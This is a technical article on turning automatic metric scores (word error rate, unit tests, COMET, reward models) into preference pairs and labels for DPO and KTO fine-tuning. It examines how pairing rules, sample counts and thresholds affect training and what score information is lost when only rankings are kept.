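# Training on preferences made from automatic metrics: what ranking by score hides

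## Metrics, human preferences, and the DPO and KTO losses

Preference optimization fine-tunes a generative model on comparisons that mark one output as better than another for the same prompt. Researchers developed it for comparisons made by people, chiefly to make chat models more helpful and factual. Developers now also use it with automatic metrics. A program scores the outputs and ranks them by score, and training treats this ranking as if it were a person's preference.

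In *Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction*, for example, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a model to isolate one person's voice from a recording of two people talking at once. The model generates 16 candidate extractions for each recording by random sampling, and software, rather than human listeners, scores them. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the "chosen" output and the lowest-scoring one becomes the "rejected" output. The other 14 are not used. The team then trains the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a loss function that raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one.

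Speech synthesis uses similar methods. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), which presents a text-to-speech model, picks winners and losers by error rate, speaker similarity, loudness consistency and other automatic scores, while *EmpDPO* (2026) ranks candidates with a detector of spoken emphasis. The practice dates back to the paper that introduced DPO, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). In one of its three experiments, a sentiment classifier rather than a person determined which of two film-review continuations was better.

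A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A synthetic preference is one where metric scores, rather than a person, determine which output is chosen. The score gap is the difference between the two outputs' scores. The speech pipeline does not keep this gap after creating the pair.

### Programmatic metrics

A programmatic metric is a score that software gives an output, using fixed rules or a trained scoring model, without a person judging that output. People may still have helped create the metric, for example by writing test cases or by rating earlier outputs that were used to train the scoring model.

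Unit tests, small programs that check whether code returns the right answers, come closest to a pure rule. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs each candidate program against the problem's test suite and records 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The score is exact about what the tests check, but it is coarse, because a program that fails on one unusual input gets the same 0 as a program that gets everything wrong.

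Word error rate is measured with a second model, a speech recogniser, which transcribes the audio. A script counts the substituted, missing and inserted words in the transcript relative to the correct text, then divides by the number of words in that text. One wrong word in a ten-word sentence gives 0.1, and lower is better. Peng and colleagues use Whisper Large V3 as the recogniser. If Whisper mistranscribes a clearly spoken word, the error rate rises just as it would for a garbled one.

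A learned metric computes its whole score with a trained network. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built one for machine translation. A multilingual encoder turns the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation into vectors, and a smaller network maps products and differences of those vectors to a single number. Training minimises the squared error between that number and a quality score from people. One version was trained on about 173,000 examples to predict how much editing a translation had needed. Another was trained on 12,000 examples to predict a score based on errors that annotators had marked as minor, major or critical.

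This is much like a reward model, the network that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains to predict which output people will prefer. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) treats the two as closely related because both take generated content and return a goodness score, but distinguishes them by scope and use. A metric usually measures one narrow aspect of quality on a continuous scale, so that researchers can monitor a system and compare results across organisations. A reward model has to cover many tasks, often learns from pairwise choices, and reflects the policies of the company that will deploy the model. The distinction is not strict, since Rei and colleagues also trained a version of COMET on ranked pairs of translations.

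Gehrmann tested a small, three-year-old relative of COMET on a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that people had rated higher. On hard English-to-Chinese pairs, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. A metric can therefore work well as a reward model in one setting and poorly in another, and a pipeline that ranks candidates by metric uses it as one.

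### What repeated human choices carry

DPO inherits its idea of a preference from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each output has a hidden quality, or reward, $r$, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference:

$$p(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

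The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the reward difference from how people's choices split. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the difference is about 1; if 95 do, it is about 3. Each person supplies only one bit, but together their choices show how much better A is. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimising the usual Bradley-Terry loss fits the choice probabilities in the data as closely as the model allows, and recovers them exactly when some set of rewards can generate them.

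A program has no such spread. Run a deterministic metric a hundred times on the same two outputs and it returns the same order a hundred times, whether the score gap is huge or trivial. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran into this when they put a large reward model in the place of human annotators and always marked the higher-scoring output as preferred. They describe the resulting labels as miscalibrated, because the labels leave out the scoring model's confidence. (They had also tried drawing labels at random according to the scores, and got noisier results.)

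Human preference data has flaws too. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that real datasets typically hold a single comparison for each pair of outputs, which can't show how often people would prefer one to the other. A trained model can only partly make up for this by pooling many similar pairs. Human choices can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the violations of the Bradley-Terry assumption, along with annotators who want different things.

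That last case makes it harder to infer the strength of a preference from how much annotators disagree. If 70% of choices favour A, everyone may mildly prefer A and choose it 70% of the time, or 70% of people may always choose A and the other 30% always choose B. Bradley-Terry assigns both populations the same reward difference, although nobody in the second has a weak preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that asking the same person twice distinguishes the two populations. Two different annotators disagree 42% of the time in either population, but one annotator asked twice disagrees with herself 42% of the time in the first and never in the second. Some researchers therefore look for other measures of strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests response times and explicit "slight" or "clear" ratings alongside agreement between annotators.

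A metric pipeline scores items, sorts them by score, and then discards the scores, which can only remove information. This does not make comparing worse than scoring for people, because, as *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out, a person who compares two items is not sorting scores made earlier.

### From the reward to the DPO loss

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to earn high reward without straying far from where it started. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an output, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to that output, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. Training looks for the $\pi_\theta$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

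$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and outputs that the model samples. KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. The constant $\beta>0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference policy.

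Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about this objective, which is that its best solution has a closed form. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi_\theta$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$. The ideal model is therefore the reference policy with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

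On its own this is of little practical use, since computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible output. The trick is to solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so that term cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice in terms of the model's own probabilities. Fitting those probabilities to the observed choices by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss. It is easiest to read with a symbol for an output's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its trained to its reference probability:

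$$u(y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The chosen output is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "loser"). The average now runs over $\mathcal{D}$, the dataset of preference pairs. The difference $u(y_w)-u(y_l)$ is the implicit margin. Training starts with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, with $\beta=0.1$, the margin becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows.

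This assumes that the choices follow Bradley-Terry and that the network is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses the first assumption and notes that theorists have studied it less than the guarantees that depend on it. Other losses keep the implicit margin but change the function applied to it. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), for instance, replaces $-\log\sigma$ with a squared penalty that pushes each pair's margin toward a fixed, finite value.

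### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) dispenses with pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for single outputs that carry a label, desirable or undesirable, and borrowed its shape from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

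$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

with $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the log-ratio from DPO before multiplication by $\beta$. The value $v$ rises when a desirable output becomes more probable or an undesirable one less so. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much the two kinds of example count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies to $y$; it only keeps the loss from going negative. In this loss $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off, which in practice also limits drift from the reference policy.

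The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference policy. If the model makes a desirable output more likely through a broad change that also shifts its other outputs, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require slow sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a small batch with the output that belongs to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They do not backpropagate through $z_0$.

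Unit test results work directly with KTO because pass and fail already serve as its two labels, desirable and undesirable. For a continuous score, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labeling examples above a threshold desirable and those below it undesirable, and giving more weight to high-magnitude scores. If the labels are imbalanced, the loss weights for desirable and undesirable examples, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, can compensate. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable, they would set $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15.

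### Other uses of the same scores

A developer with a metric can use best-of-n sampling instead of training on pairs or labels. This method draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. The chosen output in the speech pipeline is the best of 16. Gao and colleagues give the resulting KL divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses the scores themselves. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it samples a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. An output that scores far above the mean is therefore reinforced more strongly than one that scores just above it.

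Any of these methods can lead to overoptimization, which is training or selecting on a proxy measure past the point where it stops improving, or starts to harm, what the proxy stands for. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization for reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar declines under DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model.

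In the 16-candidate pipeline, the DPO loss does not distinguish between a recording whose best and worst candidates differ by forty points of word error rate and one where they differ by half a point. How much this harms the model remains an open question. Some of the scores are also wrong, and after sorting, a label based on a recogniser's mishearing looks like any other. Sorting might reduce the effect of such errors, or it might only hide how large they were. The word "preference" is also questionable here, because the DPO derivation begins with the probability that a person would choose one output over another, and no person chose between the outputs in this pipeline.

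## How scores are turned into pairs and labels

Pairing the best and worst of 16 candidates is one of many possible rules. Before training, a developer must decide which model produces the candidates, how many to sample, which ones to pair, how to handle near-ties, how to combine several metrics into one ranking and, for KTO, which score separates desirable outputs from undesirable ones. The standard DPO and KTO losses do not take the scores as input, so the scores affect training only through these decisions.

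Most controlled experiments on this use chat models. A reward model or a prompted language model supplies the scores, and another language model judges the trained model's answers. The numbers from these experiments may not hold when the scores come from word error rate or unit tests, which are wrong in different ways.

### Where the candidates come from

Many pipelines sample candidates from the model they will train. For *Voxtral TTS*, Mistral began with held-out voice recordings. A language model took each recording's transcript and a randomly chosen persona and wrote a text that continued or answered the transcript. The speech model then read each text aloud several times in the recorded voice, and the winners and losers came from these readings.

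Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, used two models instead. No preference data existed for English-to-Slovene translation, so they had GaMS-9B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, and EuroLLM-9B-Instruct translate the same Wikipedia and news articles. They labelled many pairs with simple rules, preferring a Slovene translation to one in the wrong language, and a complete translation to one less than half as long as the source. They ranked the remaining pairs with a metric related to COMET that needs no human reference translation. They also made rejected outputs by adding an unwanted opening, such as "Slovene translation:", to a good translation.

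For an agent that uses software tools, the candidates can be single turns. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) samples several alternative next turns from the same point in a task and runs each to the end. The final outcome determines the label, but only the turns where the runs diverged go into the preference pair.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared sources of preference pairs using 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with scored responses. In one setup, they sampled five responses from a single model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In another, they took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B and used a reward model to choose the winner. A third setup used the same two responses but always marked Gemma's as chosen, because Gemma is the stronger model overall.

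The results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat started at 12.6%. Training on its own samples raised this to 22.4%, while training on the Gemma-Mistral pairs gave 14.1% with reward-model labels and 13.3% with fixed labels. For the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, the fixed labels lowered the win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%. The Gemma responses contained more emojis and differed in other aspects of style, and these differences also appeared in the trained models' answers.

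In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got their best results from mixed pairs, with one response from the model in training and one from another model. Averaged over several benchmarks, mixed pairs scored 2.56 points higher than pairs of the model's own responses and 1.38 points higher than pairs of outside responses. This result does not contradict Huang and Goyal's, because their two-model pairs included no responses from the model in training.

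Mixing helped only when either response could be the preferred one. When He and colleagues always labeled the model's own response as preferred and the outside one as rejected, the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4. Doing the reverse gave 15.9. In both studies, training went badly when an output's source predicted its label. A model can then lower its loss by learning to tell the sources apart, without learning which output is better.

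### How many candidates to sample

In best-of-n sampling, a larger $n$ gives a higher top score. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also gives better training pairs, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each prompt, they sampled between 5 and 200 responses, scored them with a reward model, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and trained with DPO.

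More samples did not reliably help any of the four models. The base Llama's results fluctuated, and the tuned Mistral's improved slightly before declining. The decline was clearest for the tuned Llama, which Xiao and colleagues also trained with 400 samples per prompt. Its length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. It scored only 23.8% before DPO, so training on the pairs still helped, but going from 5 samples to 400 lowered the win rate by about three points. The 16 candidates in the speech pipeline fall within the range where best-versus-worst pairing still worked for this model.

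Xiao and colleagues explain the decline with extreme value theory. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the expected score gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples is roughly

$$2\sigma_r\sqrt{2\log n}$$

DPO computes its loss from its own implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so every pair starts at $\log 2$, however large its score gap. The score gap keeps growing with $n$, but the argument that this leaves little to learn because $\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ approaches zero puts the scores where the implicit rewards belong.

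The score gap can therefore affect training only indirectly, for instance if extreme pairs are easier to tell apart and their implicit margins grow quickly. Training curves from Xiao and colleagues, who compared six datasets, are consistent with this explanation. Training on best-versus-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss, but models trained on less extreme pairs won more comparisons, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting. Sampling more outputs also raises the chance that the top-scoring one ranks first because of an error in the metric.

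### Which outputs to pair

To separate the effect of the pairing rule from that of sample size, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of their scores. They picked out seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma_r$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma_r$. Seven responses allow 21 pairings, and with four starting models this meant training 84 models. They repeated part of the experiment on the tuned Llama with 400 responses per prompt:

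| Chosen | Rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| highest of 5 | lowest of 5 | 45.2% |
| highest | lowest | 42.0% |
| highest | $\mu-2\sigma_r$ | 49.1% |
| highest | $\mu-\sigma_r$ | 48.3% |
| highest | $\mu$ | 48.2% |
| highest | $\mu+\sigma_r$ | 42.3% |
| highest | $\mu+2\sigma_r$ | 28.4% |
| $\mu+2\sigma_r$ | $\mu-2\sigma_r$ | 50.7% |

Small gaps did badly, as expected, but choosing the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one also did badly, which is more surprising. Moving the rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma_r$ up to the mean removes a large part of the gap but lowers performance by less than one point, while moving it down to the lowest-scoring response lowers performance by seven. The lowest of 400 normally distributed scores is only about $3\sigma_r$ below the mean, so a handful of responses at the bottom cause the damage. Perhaps these are broken in ways that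 the model rarely repeats, and learning to avoid them teaches it little about ordinary answers.

Xiao and colleagues turn this into a simple rule that rejects the lowest-scoring of five random samples and chooses the highest-scoring of all $n$. With this rule, performance generally rose as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for the tuned Llama after 100. The rule uses scores to avoid the extreme bottom of the range, but the loss is computed the same way for these pairs as for any others.

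Huang and Goyal select pairs by the score gap relative to how much the two outputs differ overall. Their measure, the Distance Calibrated Reward Margin or DCRM, is

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the score gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one output into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. Two long answers with different structure, tone and length may also differ in correctness, but DPO gives the model no hint about which difference mattered. A pair with a high DCRM differs a lot in score and little in everything else. The average score gaps in their data were between 0.01 and 0.04, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the numerator is close to a quarter of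 the gap.

Across training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with gains on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the probability difference. Huang and Goyal also reselected pairs from the same five responses per prompt, taking the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the largest score gap. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%, although the average score gap fell from 0.042 to 0.036. For LLaMA-2, the win rate barely changed, from 22.36% to 22.41%.

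LLaMA-2 reached only 14.8% with the score gap left out of the formula and the most similar outputs selected. Leaving out edit distance raised its AlpacaEval result to 24.0% but lowered its result on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 16.1% to 14.6%. So the score gap is necessary, but the case for each distance term is weaker.

Other recipes make many pairs from each prompt. In *JoyVoice* (2025), the speech team at the Chinese retailer JD generates $N$ versions of each text and measures character error rate (CER), which is word error rate counted in characters. It then pairs every version without errors with every version that has any:

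$$\mathcal{P}=\{s_i:\mathrm{CER}(s_i)=0\}\times\{s_j:\mathrm{CER}(s_j)>0\}$$

If 4 of 10 versions are perfect, the text yields 24 pairs. If only one is perfect, it yields 9, and if all or none are, it yields none. Training therefore concentrates on texts that the model reads correctly about half the time. The rule doesn't account for how bad an error is, so a version with one wrong character and one that is gibberish count equally as rejected outputs.

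The recipe nonetheless lowered the metric it used. When JD's team applied it to a two-stage version of the model, the character error rate fell from 1.13% to 0.73% on the benchmark's Chinese test set and from 6.07% to 5.56% on a set of hard sentences. Word error rate in English fell from 1.75% to 1.45%. Recordings of people reading the Chinese test sentences have a character error rate of 1.26%, so by this metric the synthetic voice was already more accurate than human speakers before preference training.

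*Q-Reflector* (2026) also sorts outputs into correct and incorrect, but limits the number of pairs. Its model gives a verdict on an action in a graphical interface, with a rationale, based on screenshots taken before and after the action. From five responses per input, the pipeline keeps at most two with the wrong verdict and pairs each with a response that got the verdict right. The pipeline drops inputs without both kinds of response, and 880 inputs produced 559 pairs. The label depends only on the verdict, but the DPO loss covers every token of the response. A response with a correct verdict and a faulty rationale can therefore become the chosen output, and training then raises the probability of the faulty rationale.

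### Ties and small gaps

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rates the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If a pipeline keeps these near-ties, DPO treats them like any other pair.

The usual remedy is to require a minimum gap between scores. Vajda and colleagues kept a pair ranked by the COMET-type metric only if the scores differed by more than 0.05, so that noise in the metric would not be treated as a preference. Together with the other selection steps, this cut 107,000 pairs of translations to about 35,000. Pairs ranked by the metric made up 55% of the final set. The rest were rule-based pairs, which targeted output in the wrong language (22%), the artificial prefixes (20%) and truncation (3%). In tests on Wikipedia articles, the trained model made language or formatting errors in 0.8% of cases, compared with 12% before training.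 The rule-based pairs target those errors, so this improvement is weak evidence of what the metric-ranked pairs contributed.

A filter of this kind guarantees only that the score gap in each pair exceeds 0.05. Training still treats a gap of 0.06 the same as one of 0.30. With binary scores, the filter only removes ties. *Davinci-Tool* requires a minimum gap of 1.0 between outcomes scored 0 or 1, so every remaining pair has the same gap.

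He et al. tested how large the score gap between the two responses in a pair should be. They collected responses from 17 open models and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct grade them from 0 to 9. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 pairs with a gap of 1, a gap of 2 or 3, or a gap of at least 4. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best results over six benchmarks, beating the smaller gap by 1.29 points and the larger gaps by 5.42.

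They also varied the score of the chosen response while keeping the distribution of score gaps the same. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. Preference pairs don't record the scores, so a 9 against a 7 and a 3 against a 1 both become "chosen" and "rejected".

The advantage of moderate gaps looks smaller in a second experiment, where He and colleagues added one selection rule at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs. Preferring moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, requiring a high score for the chosen response raised it by 1.36, and mixing the model's own responses with outside ones raised it by 0.65. Selecting prompts on which different models' responses received similar scores added a further 1.07. Developers who use scores only to filter pairs by gap may therefore be neglecting more useful information, such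 as how good the chosen response is and how much scores vary within a prompt.

The same study compared two ways of ranking responses with a language model as the grader. Grading each response separately and then sorting by score worked better than showing the grader two responses at once, with an average of 43.5 after training compared with 41.5.

### Combining several metrics

Voxtral's pipeline uses word error rate, speaker similarity, loudness, language-model judges and UTMOS-v2, a network that predicts the average rating listeners would give a recording. Mistral gives no formula or threshold for combining these metrics, so it is unclear which metric takes priority when a clearer reading sounds less like the speaker.

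Mistral used the DPO stage to try to improve word error rate and speaker similarity. Word error rate fell in eight of nine languages, most in German (from 4.08% to 0.83%), but rose in Hindi from 3.39% to 4.99%. UTMOS scores rose slightly in all nine languages, but speaker similarity stayed within 0.01 of its earlier value. Either similarity rarely determined which sample was preferred, or the samples hardly differed in it.

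The rise in UTMOS is weak evidence of better speech, because Mistral says the score correlates only weakly with human preference. The team stopped training after one pass through the data because longer training on synthetic data made the voice more robotic.

Instruction-following recipes often require an output to pass every check. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), a language model writes a small checking function for each constraint in a prompt, such as a word limit. A function enters the pipeline only if it runs and gets at least five of six test cases right, and the language model writes those cases too. The pipeline multiplies the results:

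$$a_k=\prod_i v_i(y_k)$$

Each $v_i(y_k)$ is 1 if response $y_k$ meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so $a_k$ is 1 only if $y_k$ meets every constraint. As with unit tests, a response that fails one constraint gets the same 0 as one that fails them all.

The all-or-nothing rule also affects which prompts yield pairs. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) pairs a response that meets all constraints with one that fails at least one, and obtains pairs for 31,751 prompts. Of the prompts that models fully satisfy, 54% have one constraint and only 2% have five. Models also tend to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones. The hardest prompts, where the model has most to learn, therefore yield the fewest pairs.

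Ranking responses by the number of constraints they satisfy would keep more prompts, but the chosen response can violate constraints that the rejected one meets. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) gives the example of one response that meets constraints A, B, C and D and another that meets D, E and F. The first is chosen because it meets four constraints rather than three, but training on this pair may teach the model to disregard E and F, which only the rejected response meets.

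The proposed solution is for the pipeline to change the prompt by reversing the constraints that the first response failed. For instance, a requirement of fewer than 100 words would become a requirement of at least 100. The first response now meets all six constraints, while the second meets only D, so the score gap grows from one constraint to five. This method does not require better metrics.

A stricter rule keeps a pair only if the chosen output is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test set for models that judge instruction following, uses this rule. Its annotators also remove pairs in which both responses break a constraint but the one ranked lower breaks it less severely, since pass-or-fail judgements do not record severity.

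Vajda and colleagues avoid the weighting problem by applying their checks in order. Wrong language and truncation decide a pair before the translation metric is used, so a fluent text in the wrong language can't win on its score. This works for defects that no other quality could make up for, but it would not help with Voxtral's clarity and speaker similarity, where a small gain in one may be worth a small loss in the other.

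### Where KTO's threshold goes

KTO labels single outputs, so a threshold replaces the pairing rule. With a threshold of 5% word error rate, recordings at 4.9% and 5.1% get opposite labels, while recordings at 5.1% and 60% get the same one. Unlike a pair, the label reflects an output's absolute score rather than its rank among a few alternatives. If all the samples for a text are poor, best-versus-worst pairing still marks one as chosen, while KTO can label them all undesirable.

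For code, the tests supply the threshold automatically. Nechnech and colleagues, who label each function within a program separately, checked whether the tests were necessary by replacing them with a language model's judgement and retraining the same 3-billion-parameter coding model. The judge agreed with the tests on 73.2% of functions overall, but on 94.1% of failing functions and only 52.2% of passing ones. It therefore labelled almost half of the passing functions undesirable, much as a threshold set far too high would. The retrained model performed worse, especially on BigCodeBench Hard and LiveCodeBench.

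A continuous score has no natural pass mark. Nath and colleagues criticise KTO for often reducing such scores to two labels, and their own method uses two thresholds to create three. On UltraFeedback's scale from 1 to 10, they accept responses that score at least 7, reject those below 4 and treat the rest as partially accepted. For a dataset of summaries without such scores, they set the thresholds at the 66th and 33rd percentiles of experts' confidence ratings. Fixed thresholds accept more outputs as a model improves, while percentile thresholds place about a third in the bottom category even if every output is good.

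Nath and colleagues use a loss that treats a pair according to where both scores fall. If the responses score 9 and 8, the model is trained only to imitate the better one. If they score 3 and 2, training only lowers the probability of the worse one. If one is above 7 and the other below 4, training does both and adds a DPO-style comparison. The first two pairs have the same gap, and DPO would treat them the same way. The method recovers some of the score information that DPO discards, but it requires two thresholds and a table of weights, which Nath and colleagues chose partly by intuition because they could not run a full search.

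Labels on single outputs also let developers use prompts that pairing rules throw away. JoyVoice's rule makes no pair from a text that the model always reads perfectly or gets wrong, while KTO can use both kinds of text. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) compares KTO on paired and unpaired speech samples. For a female voice, accuracy was 0.93 with unpaired data, compared with 0.65 with paired data and 0.68 before training. Character error rate was slightly higher with unpaired data (0.079) than with paired data (0.066), but both were well below the starting model's 0.128.

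## What the losses lose when only the order is kept

Suppose a metric scores three outputs for one prompt. A and B are almost tied at 0.90 and 0.89, and C is far worse at 0.20. Best-versus-worst pairing marks A as chosen and C as rejected, and leaves B out. A rule that uses every pair adds A over B and B over C.

### Different metrics, identical pairs

Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.79 and 0.04 but leaves every pair the same, as does any other change that preserves the order. In general, if $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(s_i)>g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i>s_j$. A different metric could give the outputs 0.90, 0.21 and 0.20, so that B is about as bad as C, and still produce the same pairs. The two metrics therefore yield the same dataset, the same DPO loss and, with the same random seed, the same trained model.

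This stops being true once a pipeline uses the size of the scores. A minimum gap of 0.05, like the one Vajda and colleagues used for translations, removes pair A–B under the original metric and pair B–C under the other. Without such a filter, a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 0.70, because the DPO loss depends only on a pair's implicit margin.

Measuring the trained model's win rate with the same metric would not recover the score gap. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone is a form of win rate. It averages the probability that the model's output beats a competitor's, and an evaluator may first apply a strictly increasing function $h$ to each probability. For human preferences, $h$ matters because it determines whether a rise from 50% to 60% counts for more than a rise from 90% to 100%. Apart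 from ties, a deterministic metric produces only the probabilities 0 and 1, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.70, and every finite $h$ ranks models the same way.

### Labels that sometimes disagree

One way to preserve the gap is to draw the labels at random, so that the better output wins more often when its lead is larger:

$$p(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{0.1}\right)$$

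| Pair | Score gap | How often the better output wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.01 | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| B over C | 0.69 | 99.90% | 6.9 |
| A over C | 0.70 | 99.91% | 7.0 |

Multiplying the log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) by 0.1 gives the score gap, so the gap can be recovered from the label frequencies but not from a single label.

DPO can use this information. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* shows that the loss is lowest when each pair's margin equals its log-odds, if the model can set the margins freely. It also shows that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when the log-odds add up around every triangle of outputs, as they do here, since 0.1 plus 6.9 is 7.0. But the paper's analysis of how closely DPO can fit preferences assumes that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, which is false for a metric that always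 ranks A above B.

Random labels are noisy, so a developer would need about 1,600 of them for the pair A–B to distinguish 52.5% from 50% with reasonable confidence. The developer also has to judge how much a point of the metric is worth when choosing the divisor. With 0.01 instead of 0.1, A would beat B 73% of the time. Some losses avoid the sampling noise by using the score gap directly, but they still need a divisor or similar scale.

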